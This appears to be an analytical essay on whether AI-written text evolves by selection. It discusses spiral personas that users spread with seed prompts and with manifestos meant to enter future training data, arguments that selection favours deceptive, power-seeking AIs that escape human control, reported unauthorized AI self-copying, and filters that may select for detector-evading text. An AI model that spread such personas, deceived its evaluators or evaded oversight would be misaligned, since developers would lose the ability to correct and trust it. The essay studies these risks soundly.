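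Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, a few in the following months, and a surge at the start of April. Nearly all of them began with ChatGPT, probably with its GPT-4o model. Lopez considers OpenAI's March 27 update to that model the most likely trigger. On April 10, OpenAI also gave ChatGPT a memory of past chats. Users said this helped, but it came slightly too late to explain the surge.

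Users spread the personas in several ways. "Seeds" are short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and about half worked. "Spores" are files that define one particular persona so it can continue in a new chat or in another company's model. Users also posted long manifestos that their chatbots had written, many explicitly meant to get these ideas into the training data of future models.

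Seeds come closest to reproducing in the ordinary sense. They vary, and people test and share them. One reader of Lopez's post wrote a new seed modeled on its examples and reported that it seemed to work on Claude. But there is no record of lineages showing that a changed seed produced a correspondingly changed persona, which then led its user to pass on the changed seed.

Some of the messages carried very little detail. The personas often wrote in rows of emojis and alchemical symbols, and Lopez asked several models to translate one such message. ChatGPT, Gemini and an older Claude model all produced something about thought escaping confinement. Kimi K2 produced practical advice for working with machines, and Claude Sonnet 4 replied that it saw no message. Lopez judged the fidelity "rather poor". The symbols seem to convey a mood, and each model supplies the details.

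The personas may also resemble each other without descending from each other. Lopez thinks the main themes arose separately in most cases, citing users who were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts and assumed someone had stolen them. Lopez also believes a "spiritual bliss" state observed in Claude models was the same phenomenon. If so, Claude probably reached it independently, since, as a commenter pointed out, Claude Sonnet 4 was unlikely to have learned from anything written after January 2025, before the surge. GPT-4o apparently adopted this kind of character with little or no encouragement, which Sperber would call attraction.

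Personas that ask for publicity plausibly get more of it, as chain letters do, but Lopez's survey can't show this because it could only find personas whose users had posted. If one persona in a thousand persuaded its user to post about it, and that fraction never changed, a search of Reddit would still find almost only persuasive personas. To detect an advantage, researchers would also need a sample of private conversations and a way to count how many later personas each persona led to.

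One critic thought the comparison with parasites ignored users' reasons for spreading the text. The critic argued that if users believe a suffering mind wrote it, posting it is misguided altruism, and treating them as mere hosts is like describing Christianity without mentioning what Christians believe. Another reader replied that the personas would spread the same way whether or not their claims were true. The critic agreed, but answered that nobody can predict which texts will spread without knowing why people choose to spread them.

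The critic is right about that, but the point doesn't count against selection. If a claim to be suffering moves people to post, then something in the text is causing it to be copied, as selection requires. But nobody has compared personas that make the claim with otherwise similar ones that don't.

### Did training make the spiral personas better at spreading?

The manifestos could not have caused the April 2025 surge in these personas through training, because most of them appeared after it and the main model involved, GPT-4o, was first released in May 2024. Users carried the personas from chat to chat by pasting text into prompts, which leaves a model's weights unchanged. OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o could have included training on earlier conversations with such personas, but there is no evidence that they did.

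No one has shown that later models took up the personas more readily because of what people had posted. Enthusiasts complained that GPT-5 was less prone to the personas than GPT-4o, but that comparison isn't a fair test, because GPT-5 may not have learned from the posts and OpenAI may have trained the tendency out. A fair test would compare matched models trained with and without the manifestos. In the experiment by Roe and colleagues, the bliss persona used much the same language about spirals and flames, and it usually didn't grow stronger when models learned from its text.

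The phenomenon has since shrunk. In the comments on *Persona Parasitology*, the person who had tracked the original cases reported that only about half were still active in December 2025. The moderator of a Reddit forum on AI safety thought such submissions had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level. Several commenters attributed the decline to the withdrawal of GPT-4o, which OpenAI first retired in August 2025 and brought back within days after users protested.

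A virus that loses its main host also becomes rarer, so the decline doesn't refute selection. But it suggests that much of the personas' spread depended on one unusually receptive model, and it gives no sign that they adapted to others, even though most large models could keep such a persona going once it was established. The December figure may also reflect an ordinary loss of interest. Many people who take up a new enthusiasm on Reddit have probably dropped it eight months later, and nobody has compared that dropout rate with the rate for the personas.

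### The cases against Lewontin's conditions

In the table, a difference in fitness counts only if the variant itself seems to have caused it.

| Case | Variation | Heredity | Difference in fitness | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | Yes, between answers to the same task | Yes, within a model's training; likely but unproven between models | Yes, through the reward, unless goblins only accompanied playfulness | The reward acted on each model afresh |
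| "Vegetative electron microscopy" | Yes, some models wrote the correct term | Yes, from web text | None evident | Models all learned it from the same scans; paper mills copied it |
| Jones Foods transcripts | No competing versions | Yes, through pretraining | None evident | A large block of data entered by accident |
| Wrong maker | Yes, models name different makers | Probably, from ChatGPT's text | Probably negative | Models guess the best-known company |
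| Sydney | Yes, compared with Bing's usual manner | Yes, partly through journalism | Probably, because its strangeness attracted attention | Microsoft's publicity |
| Spiral personas | Yes, in seeds and personas | Partly, through prompts; not shown through training | Plausible but unmeasured | GPT-4o produced them readily by itself |

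## How long is a generation, and how many have there been?

The Jones Foods transcripts passed through the text loop once, and the goblins perhaps a few times between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. Selection usually needs many more generations than that to change a population much. How much it could have changed model-generated text by now depends on how long each pass takes and how many there has been time for since ChatGPT came out.

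### From a web page to a new model

On the public route, someone publishes a model's text and a crawler copies it. A developer stops adding text to the corpus on a date called the training cutoff, and later releases a new model trained on that corpus. The generation is complete when people publish what the new model writes.

Crawling can be quick. Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026) report in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* that Common Crawl collected 2.14 billion pages between August 7 and 20 and published them on August 24. Common Crawl now releases a scan about once a month, but each scan covers only part of the web, so a given page may wait much longer to be collected.

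Models are usually released months after their knowledge cutoff. GPT-6 Astra's knowledge ends on April 30, 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the company released the model in the EU on September 3, about four months later. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) gives dates that imply a gap of about two months for Claude Opus 5 and five for Claude Fable 5. Some models have older training data. *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, a report from April 2026, describes a model trained on Common Crawl pages up to October 2025. GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025 with a knowledge cutoff of September 30, 2024, more than 13 months earlier.

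Even before the cutoff, the newest text may have little influence. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on public information through July 2025, but describes its knowledge as most reliable only through January. People keep writing about events for months after they happen, so a corpus probably contains less about its final months than about earlier ones. It would also contain less about a persona that had only just appeared.

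### Counting the turns since ChatGPT

A model can learn from text that another model put on the web only if its training cutoff comes after the other model's release. The table shows the longest chain, among a set of well-known models, in which each model could have learned from the one before it. Most of the cutoffs come from Anthropic's *Models overview* and its help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. The first comes from a note by the programmer Simon Willison.

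| Turn | Model | Training cutoff | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ChatGPT | | November 2022 |
| 1 | Claude 2 | Early 2023 | July 2023 |
| 2 | Claude 3 Haiku | August 2023 | March 2024 |
| 3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | June 2024 |
| 4 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | July 2024 | October 2024 |
| 5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | November 2024 | February 2025 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4 | March 2025 | May 2025 |
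| 7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | September 2025 |
| 8 | GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
| 9 | Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | July 2026 |

That makes nine generations of about five months each. This is close to a best case, because several links in the chain leave only a month or so for people to post a new model's text and for a crawler to find it. In those cases, very little of the text would have made it into the next corpus. If people need about half a year to post enough of it, the chain shrinks to four generations of about 11 months each, through Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

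### More releases than generations

Counting releases would give a much higher number. Anthropic released 13 Claude models in about a year, from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5.2, but they seem to have only four cutoffs between them. For example, Anthropic gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Opus 4.8 therefore can't have learned from Opus 4.7 text that people posted after that model's release, so the two belong to the same generation on the public route.

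Models with the same cutoff may share a corpus, or even a base model (the pretrained model that post-training turns into a product), but outsiders often can't tell whether they do. The Next Web called GPT-5.5 OpenAI's first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5, which would mean that the GPT-5 models in between had an older base. But OpenAI states in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) that GPT-5.2 was not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, and gives a crawl period that ends almost a year after GPT-5.1's cutoff. The Next Web may have meant something narrower by "fully retrained". OpenAI's summary also covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so a new version number doesn't necessarily mean new training text.

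### Faster turns inside a company

A developer can train a new model on text from its earlier models without waiting for anyone to post or crawl that text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) lists GPT-5.4 as a source of synthetic data, and the summary for GPT-6 Astra lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Text could therefore have passed from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, which is two generations in the six months between March and September 2026. The true interval could be longer or shorter, because a company can use a model before releasing it.

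Some of GPT-6 Astra's training data dates from as late as August 6, four weeks before release, although OpenAI's crawl ended around May. The later data must have come from outside that crawl.

Rounds within a single training project can be much shorter still. The five-week Value Dynamics project, in which a judge picked the training data, ran 367 rounds in total with small models. A large commercial model needs more computing and more checks, but a round of writing answers, choosing some and fine-tuning on them could plausibly take a week or less. Such rounds form a line of descent only if each uses text from the model that the previous round produced.

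### Old text goes on reproducing

Text from GPT-5.4 helped train GPT-5.5, and text from both models then helped train GPT-6 Astra. Biological generations overlap in this way when parents are still breeding after their offspring have started to breed.

The overlap is far greater on the public route. OpenAI's crawled pages for GPT-6 Astra go back to about March 2013, five years further than those for GPT-5.5. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a new corpus built entirely from scans made between 2013 and 2024. New scans also contain many old pages. Only 0.7 billion of the 2.14 billion pages in the August 2026 scan had web addresses that Common Crawl had never visited.

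Many plants have something similar in a seed bank, a store of seeds that lie dormant in the soil. This year's flowers may come from seeds that fell last year or ten years ago. Unlike a seed, which sprouts only once, a page in a corpus can help train any number of models. Developers do limit how much an old page gains from repeated copying. *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, kept only the most recent copy when it found duplicates across 104 Common Crawl scans.

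Seed banks slow evolution. *Principles of seed banks* (2020) distinguishes a weak seed bank, in which dormancy is fairly short, from a strong one, in which it lasts for a number of generations comparable to the population size. In a weak bank where individuals spend β generations on average, two lineages take β² times as long to trace back to a common ancestor. If β is 5, they take 25 times as long, so drift is much weaker. Selection slows by less, and *Effects of population- and seed bank noise on neutral evolution* (2017) explains that it therefore becomes stronger relative to drift.

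The same pattern appears in Riis's model. If new text replaces only a fifth of the corpus in each generation, selection changes a phrase's frequency by about a fifth as much as it would if the whole corpus were replaced. For a new batch of the same size, the random variance falls to a twenty-fifth. Old text therefore slows the spread of a useful variant but also makes it less likely to disappear by chance.

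### How fast could selection work?

Suppose that a phrase starts in 1% of texts, that models copy it perfectly, and that each text with the phrase leaves w copies for every copy of a text without it. With full replacement, selection multiplies the odds of finding the phrase by w in each generation. Going from 1% to 50% means going from odds of 1 to 99 to even odds, so the number of generations is

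n = ln 99 / ln w

This gives about 48 generations for a 10% advantage (w = 1.1) and about 7 for a twofold one (w = 2).

If new text replaces only a fraction α of the corpus, the phrase's frequency p changes in each generation to

p′ = (1 − α)p + αwp / (1 + (w − 1)p)

With α = 0.2 and a twofold advantage, the phrase appears in 1.98% of the first new batch, but four fifths of the corpus is still old text with a frequency of 1%, so the overall frequency is only about 1.2%. If the calculation is repeated, the phrase passes 50% in the 28th generation. With a 10% advantage, reaching that point takes 235 generations.

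| Length of a generation | 10% advantage, full replacement | 10% advantage, α = 0.2 | Twofold advantage, full replacement | Twofold advantage, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months (public route) | 44 years | 215 years | 6 years | 26 years |
| 5 months (public route, best case) | 20 years | 98 years | 3 years | 12 years |
| 3 months (internal, model to model) | 12 years | 59 years | 2 years | 7 years |
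| 1 week (internal, round to round) | 11 months | 4.5 years | 7 weeks | 6 months |

A share of 0.2 is probably too high for web text, because another year of monthly scans would add only about a tenth to the 104 used for Olmo 3, and people wrote much of the text in those scans. A share of 0.2 may be too low for the internal route, where a developer can write a completely new fine-tuning set for every round. In all these cases, imperfect copying would slow the phrase's spread further or stop it from ever reaching 50%.

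Over the nine turns since ChatGPT's release, a phrase with a twofold advantage could have gone from 1% to 84% with full replacement each turn, but only to about 5% with 20% replacement (α = 0.2). A phrase with a 10% advantage could have reached 2.3% with full replacement and 1.2% with 20% replacement.

The "not just X" construction became 2.7 times as common on the web in about three years, or roughly seven short generations or three long ones. With α = 0.2, selection alone could have produced that increase only if the construction had an advantage of about 77% in every short generation, or nearly threefold in every long one. Advantages that large seem unlikely for a turn of phrase, so most of the rise probably came from chatbots writing more of the web.

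### Can text adapt before its surroundings change?

Selection can occur even when generations are long. Lewontin's conditions for selection include no time limit, and natural selection acts on cicadas that breed once every 17 years. If readers share one version of a persona more than another, and the next model inherits the difference, selection has occurred, even if this happens only once.

Cumulative adaptation is much harder to fit into the time available. A complicated new trait needs a series of improvements, each building on the last. If ten improvements had to spread one after another, each with a twofold advantage and full replacement, they would take about 66 generations, or 28 years at five months each. This estimate may be too long, because a second improvement can arise while the first is still fairly rare, and a person who rewrites a prompt can make several at once. Still, nine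 generations is little time for text to become finely adapted to spreading through the web and into models.

The conditions that favor a text can also change before it adapts to them. OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model most receptive to spiral personas, from ChatGPT less than two years after releasing it. Developers can replace a filter between one corpus and the next. Readers who learn to associate "delve" with chatbots may stop sharing posts that contain it.

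Keeping old text reduces the effect of such reversals. Suppose a rare habit leaves two copies per text in one generation, when readers enjoy it, and 0.4 in the next, after they tire of it. If all the text is replaced each generation, the habit's frequency changes by a factor of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 over the two generations, so it becomes rarer. If only a fifth is replaced (α = 0.2), the factors are 0.8 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88, which multiply to about 1.06, so the habit slowly spreads. Desert plants survive dry years in much the same way, because some of their seeds remain in the soil until the rain returns.

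When conditions keep changing, selection on the public route should mostly favor traits that help a text under nearly all conditions. A frightening story may appeal to readers year after year, whichever model retells it, while a string of symbols that works on only one model loses its advantage when that model is no longer used. Text on the internal route has a better chance of adapting to something specific. With weekly rounds, if the judge stayed the same for a year, even a habit with a 10% advantage could spread from 1% of answers to about half.

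## What happens to selection when developers decide what is copied?

A developer gate is a point at which a model's makers decide which text goes into training. One example is a judge that picks answers for the next round of training. Text from the open web has to pass several gates before a new model learns from it, and most of it is rejected. Some philosophers think that so much deliberate choice makes the process a poor example of Darwinian evolution. Whether they are right about text depends partly on what each gate does.

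### The gates in order

Developers first choose their sources, such as Common Crawl, a crawl of their own or licensed books. They filter the pages for quality, using simple rules or a classifier trained to recognize useful text, and remove duplicates. Some then have a model rewrite the remaining pages. After pretraining, developers choose a much smaller set of examples for fine-tuning, and in reinforcement learning they reward some of the model's own answers. The order varies a little between companies.

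| Gate | Variation | Heredity | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of sources | Variants found only on excluded sites disappear | No direct effect | Depends on where a text appears |
| Quality filters | Narrows towards whatever scores well | No direct effect | Higher for anything that goes with a high score |
| Removal of duplicates | Rare texts make up more of what remains | Weaker, because models memorize less | Exact copies stop counting |
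| Rewriting | The rewriting model's wording replaces the authors' | Good for facts, poor for wording | Depends on which pages developers choose to rewrite |
| Choice of fine-tuning data | Small, and often uniform | Strong, especially between copies of one model | Depends on who or what picks the examples |
| Reward | Limited to what the model already writes | Strong, because training continues with the same weights | Depends on the score |

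When developers choose sources, they select text by where it appears, regardless of its wording. A developer who prefers well-linked sites, where AI text is less common, will collect less AI text even without a policy on it.

Rewriting mostly affects the transmission term of the Price equation. A phrase that the rewriting model tends to produce can become common without any selective advantage, because the model can add it to any page.

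The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, documented the early stages of selection unusually well for its Olmo 3 models of 2025. It started with about 250 billion documents from Common Crawl. Out of every 1,000 documents, about 150 passed rules about matters such as spam, length, repetition and language. Removing exact duplicates left about 50, and removing near-duplicates left just under 40. A further pass cut long repeated passages, which made up about a seventh of the remaining text.

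The institute then sorted the remaining pages by topic and quality, left out the lowest-rated, and repeated the highest-rated up to seven times. So the number of copies of a text in the final corpus depended on a classifier's rating rather than the text's popularity on the web.

### What removing duplicates does to a popular text

Suppose people have pasted one notice on 1,000 web pages and another on 10. The first notice starts with a hundredfold advantage, but it loses that advantage if every copy is exact and the developer keeps only one copy of each notice.

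In practice, some people reword what they copy. Suppose the developer keeps the original of each notice, and 2% of the other copies differ enough to survive too. The popular notice's 1,000 copies then fall to about 21 in the corpus and the other notice's 10 to about 1.2, so the popular notice's advantage drops from 100-fold to about 18-fold. A joke that 100 people have each told in their own words leaves 100 copies, nearly five times as many as the popular notice.

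This filtering step also weakens heredity, because a model is much less likely to reproduce a text word for word when only one copy remains in the training data.

Neither effect does much to stock phrases or widely discussed personas. Removing duplicates therefore shifts selection from whole documents to things that can persist when the wording changes.

Removing duplicates probably also favors chatbot text over text that people copy, though no developer intends that. People usually share a chain letter by pasting it, which makes identical copies, but a thousand users who ask a chatbot for the same thing get a thousand slightly different answers, because sampling is random. Deduplication software may keep most of those answers. For example, each user's chatbot wrote its own spiral persona manifesto, so a developer who removed duplicates could easily be left with many of them.

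### Favoring a variant by accident

A developer's rule for what gets copied can be neutral towards a variant. If pages with the word "tapestry" are as long as other pages, a rule about length will change the word's share of the corpus only by chance. Developers can also favor or oppose a variant on purpose, as OpenAI did when it filtered creature words such as "goblin" out of its training data. "Goblin" had probably spread by accident, through a reward meant to encourage playfulness.

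The stricter a filter is, the more it magnifies small, accidental differences in score. Suppose that a classifier's quality scores follow a bell curve, and that pages with a certain phrase score on average a tenth of a standard deviation higher than other pages. If the developer keeps about the top half of all pages, those with the phrase pass 8% more often than the others. If the developer keeps only the top 15%, they pass about 16% more often, and with the top 1%, about 30%. A developer could easily miss such a small difference in scores, and the phrase could spread even if nobody liked it.

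*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that produced such an accident. The texts that evolved were system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, they all got the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers. Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer.

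One market charged agents 500 units for a wrong answer, while the other charged 1 unit per output token and nothing for wrong answers. When an agent went bankrupt, Claude wrote a variation on the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, and a new agent with that prompt replaced the bankrupt one. Neither the agents nor Claude was given the market's payment rules. In the market that charged for tokens, an agent whose answers were 309 tokens long, the first-round average, lost 209 units a round and was bankrupt by the fifth round.

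Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined errors. The market that charged for tokens favored prompts such as "You are a silent calculator", and there average output fell to 160 tokens and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Models do long multiplication better when they write out the steps, so accuracy and output length were strongly correlated across all the agents (r = 0.82). In 8 of the 10 runs, every final prompt descended from one founding prompt.

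Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control in which they chose at random which two agents to remove each round and which to copy. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The change wasn't statistically significant, but it may mean that Claude tends to make prompts more thorough when it rewrites them. If so, about half of the rise to 94% could have come from biased copying rather than selection. The fall to 10% is stronger evidence of selection, because selection would have had to overcome that bias.

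This is a clear case of selection on model-written text, with known parents and a neutral comparison. It also favors heredity much more than pretraining does, because the model that writes each new prompt can read the old one in full. The researchers chose the token penalty because they knew that accuracy and length are correlated. A company that penalized tokens to save money might overlook that correlation.

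### The argument about AI systems

Most of the debate about human control and natural selection concerns AI systems, not the text they generate. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI agents will meet Lewontin's conditions, because there will be many agents with different goals and abilities and the more useful ones will spread. Hendrycks calls heredity "retention" and requires only that each generation copy, learn from or be influenced by earlier ones.

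Hendrycks then argues that selection will favor selfish AIs. He calls behavior selfish if it spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends it. He expects competing companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents, and he expects those agents to deceive and seek power. This could happen fast, because a generation of AIs could last minutes instead of decades.

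Text easily passes that test for heredity, since later models learn from what earlier ones wrote. But we can infer very little about which traits will spread from the fact that text meets the conditions for selection. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions and that human intentions make no difference to whether selection takes place. They object that Hendrycks starts from this minimal definition, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody is choosing.

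Boudry and Friederich use dogs as a counterexample. Many breeds became meek and obedient under strong selection, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Domesticated animals can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and armies could do the same with AI.

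They use Godfrey-Smith's graded framework to argue that AI development is far from a paradigm case of evolution by natural selection. Engineers make large leaps instead of small changes, and companies borrow each other's ideas, which tangles the lines of descent. They give the most weight to how far intelligent agents direct the process. This isn't one of Godfrey-Smith's five dimensions, though it resembles some that Dennett later suggested for culture. Adding a dimension to Godfrey-Smith's list is fair, but the framework alone doesn't show that this one should count for so much, and Godfrey-Smith himself gives little weight to the distinction between natural and artificial selection.

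Competition could still override developers' intentions, as Hendrycks expects. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying has become much safer even though airlines compete fiercely, because passengers, regulators and courts punish airlines for crashes. They accept that AI is harder to regulate than aviation, since it has many uses and nobody fully understands how it works.

### Breeders, ecosystems and the exchange in PNAS

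In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in *PNAS*. According to its abstract, as reprinted by The Living Library, humans set the criteria and control reproduction in "breeder" scenarios, while in "ecosystem" scenarios selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Selfish replication in ecosystems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple digital systems. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reported that the three researchers want humans to keep absolute, centralized control of AI reproduction.

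The paper, as quoted by Boudry in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, also criticizes the comparison with domestication. It argues that open models are easy to copy, so users, hobbyists and competitors all do some of the selecting, which looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". It adds that selection acts at several stages. A company may select for docility, and then online platforms may select for engagement, virality or the ability to evade filters.

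Boudry answers that people are still doing the selecting even when there are many of them. Medieval farmers had no central breeding program, yet thousands of them shaped crops and dogs through separate and often unconscious decisions. If bad actors breed AI for engagement, the harm comes from what those people want, as it does with cigarettes.

Boudry's formal commentary, *Domesticated, Not Feral*, appeared in *PNAS* in July. It condenses that essay, and its main criticism is that the original paper overstates how close AI is to "a dangerous Darwinian regime". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong even under human control. People can judge complex AI only by its behavior, or "phenotype", and tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorization, which could lead to an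 ecosystem, and that the stakes justify acting before the evidence is complete.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that breeders have nearly always worked this way. For thousands of years they picked the dogs they liked without knowing anything about genes. This is true, but it helps less than he suggests. *The Selfish Machine?*, which he wrote with Friederich, mentions potato varieties that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. Breeders controlled the potatoes' reproduction completely and still got a trait they hadn't tested for.

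Much of this disagreement is about how soon AI might escape control, and both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful but say that regulators will struggle to apply it without measurable thresholds. The distinction is also hard to apply to text, because nobody knows how much of its copying happens outside developers' control.

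### Darwin's breeders

If directed selection isn't natural selection, then much of what happens to text in training isn't either. Darwin's account of breeding only partly supports the distinction between directed and natural selection.

*On the Origin of Species* (1859) begins with farmers and pigeon fanciers. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder has a definite result in mind, from unconscious selection, in which people keep and breed their best animals with no wish to change the breed. For example, two English farmers each kept a flock of pure Leicester sheep from the same original stock. After about fifty years, the flocks looked like different varieties, though neither man had intended to alter them.

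Darwin reserved the name "natural selection" for what happens without a breeder. In a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, he wrote that humans select only for their own good and nature for the good of the creature. The claim therefore describes his vocabulary correctly. But he also used breeding as evidence for what selection can do in nature, and that argument works only if both processes accumulate inherited differences in the same way. They differ in the standard that decides which organisms reproduce, which is a good reason to expect different traits.

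Unconscious selection makes the boundary less useful. The sheep farmers chose every ram deliberately but didn't intend their flocks to diverge. Most developer gates seem to work the same way. A company deliberately keeps well-written pages or rewards playful answers, but nobody chooses the verbal habits that come with them. Darwin also knew that selecting for one trait tends to change others, which he called "correlation of growth". The collapse in accuracy in the simulated market is a modern example.

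Boudry counts unconscious selection as domestication, which is reasonable if domestication means control over reproduction. But by that definition, AI can be domesticated and still end up with traits that nobody wanted or even noticed.

### How much of this applies to text?

A chatbot's reply can't copy itself, so it can't escape human control as a self-replicating agent might. But developers don't control which posts people share, and people who share them usually aren't thinking about the next training corpus. Boudry and Friederich say that looking at culture from the meme's point of view is useful when people copy without much reflection, and less useful when they steer their traditions deliberately. Text on the public route goes through both situations in every generation, when people share it and when developers select training data.

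A text's fitness is then the product of its success at the two stages. If people post one persona three times as often as another, but its pages pass the filters half as often, it still has a 1.5-fold advantage. Developers could remove that advantage by halving the pass rate again, but only if they knew which persona to look for. The comparison with breeding is much closer on the internal route.

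Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that a language model's "deception" is unlike an animal's because the model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. But if users keep and post flattering falsehoods more often than dull corrections, the falsehoods leave more copies for later models to learn from. The text could then be subject to the feedback that Boudry finds missing in models, although neither the model nor the text would have a goal. Boudry also says that a Darwinian account would need deceptive variants to beat honest ones over many generations. Text on the public route has had perhaps nine generations, and nobody has measured such an advantage.

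Filters could also select for text that gets past them. In Asian rice fields, farmers pulled up the weeds they could recognize and unintentionally selected for barnyard grass, some of which came to look very much like rice. A developer who uses a detector to remove AI-written pages will likewise miss the pages that look most human, and a model trained on those pages may write more text like them. Müller and colleagues similarly compare attempts to stamp out evolving AI with the use of antibiotics, which can lead to resistance. For text, the effect depends on the detector keeping the same weakness for several generations.

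### When people control fitness but not variation

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) models selection that humans partly control. In the model, each AI program creates variation by designing its successors, and humans set fitness by deciding how much computing power each program's descendants get. Biological mutations are mostly small and can reverse, but a program might design a successor nothing like itself. Harris represents the possible designs as an endlessly branching tree in which no program recurs.

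Long-run success in this model depends on a program's whole line of descent. Suppose program A leaves three descendants, but every later program in its line leaves only one, while program B and all its descendants leave two each. A is ahead by 3 to 2 after one generation, but B leads by 4 to 3 after the next, and its lead keeps growing. Harris measures this with a "lineage exponent", the average growth factor per generation over the long run, which is 1 for A and 2 for B.

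Human control of fitness doesn't guarantee progress. If every program can design only worse programs, fitness falls in each generation however wisely people choose. Harris proves that fitness will approach the highest value the programs can reach if fitness also has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, whose descendants all stay the same.

Developers who decide what is copied may still not get what they want. If fitness is the sum of real usefulness and success at deceiving the human evaluators, selection favors both. A program with 4 points for usefulness and 3 for deception beats an honest one with 6 for usefulness. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective performance at a well-defined task instead of on human judgment. But the choice of task matters as much as objectivity. In the simulated market, selecting on token count,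 an objective measure, left agents that were wrong 90% of the time.

The division of labor in Harris's model is close to that in the text loop, where developers set many of the standards and language models write many of the variants. The details fit less well. Unlike programs in Harris's model, phrases recur, often exactly, and a chatbot's reply has millions of parents, while each of Harris's programs has one. The model also leaves out communication between AIs, which is how text spreads. The result about deception applies best to text because it requires little more than a standard that mixes what people want with something else.

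Generating more candidates doesn't fix a bad standard. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare ordinary natural selection with a process in which agents create variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. In their model, each individual takes one of two actions, and in each generation only one of the actions succeeds, for everyone who takes it. If the first action succeeds with probability p and a fraction f of the population takes it, the population loses

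p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

of its possible growth per generation, on a logarithmic scale. The loss is zero when f equals p.

Suppose p is 0.7 and f, the share of the population taking the first action, is 0.5. The loss is 0.082, so each generation is about 8% smaller than it could have been. Suppose the agents then use an evaluator that wrongly treats 40% as the ideal. As they improve by that standard, f falls to 0.4 and the loss grows to 0.184, or about 17% per generation. Lo and Zhao prove that creating more variants only gets the population to the wrong target sooner. Selection on real outcomes can correct the error, but slowly.

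Something similar should happen when a developer has a model write a hundred answers instead of six and keeps the ones that a reward scores highest. If the reward gives higher scores to answers that mention goblins, the larger batch provides more of those answers to select from.

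## Is talk of selection here literal or a metaphor?

When a reward gives higher scores to answers with goblins, and training then makes such answers more likely, "selection" is nearly literal. Its meaning is less clear when a phrase passes through millions of readers, several companies' filters and a model's weights. Literal selection there requires real texts that differ, leave different numbers of copies and pass on their differences. The word would be a metaphor if people used it only to mean that a phrase became popular.

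People who disagree about this often apply different standards. Some ask only whether the process meets Lewontin's conditions. Others ask whether it resembles the paradigm cases, in which selection can build something as complicated as an eye. Others ask whether selection explains anything they couldn't explain otherwise. A process can meet one standard but not another. For example, the cells of a worker ant meet Lewontin's conditions but will never evolve much. Nettle cares most about explanation. Anyone can define "Darwinian" broadly enough to include culture, so Nettle asks how useful it is to do so.

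Some of the language around selection is metaphorical even where selection itself is literal. Writers on evolution often describe genes and memes as agents with strategies. In the exchange among Dennett and colleagues, Dennett quotes Godfrey-Smith, who calls this "an uneasy mix of the metaphorical and the literal". Godfrey-Smith borrows the term "Darwinian paranoia" for the habit of seeing plots behind every evolutionary outcome, and prefers to ask what would happen to a given mutation in a given population. Dennett replies that strategic language helps biologists reason, and that there is no sharp line between real agents and things we merely treat as agents. We can ask whether a text's wording led to more copies without saying that the text wanted anything, so we don't have to settle that dispute here.

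### Are Lewontin's conditions enough?

Darwin applied the term "natural selection" to words, writing in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the survival of "certain favoured words in the struggle for existence is natural selection" (quoted in Lewens, *Cultural Selection*, 2024). He was agreeing with the linguist Max Müller, who thought that shorter and easier forms kept displacing others because of their own merits.

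The best argument that selection here is literal is that Lewontin's conditions don't mention what the members of a population are made of. If some texts meet these conditions, they undergo selection in the same sense as finches do, just as "average" is literal whether we apply it to heights or prices.

By this standard, some selection of model-written text is certainly literal. In the Value Dynamics project, researchers observed a judge choosing among a model's answers, and the retrained model inherited the result. On the open web, phrases vary and later models can learn them, but nobody has shown that a phrase left more copies because of its wording. The claim that selection acts there is also literal, but it could be false.

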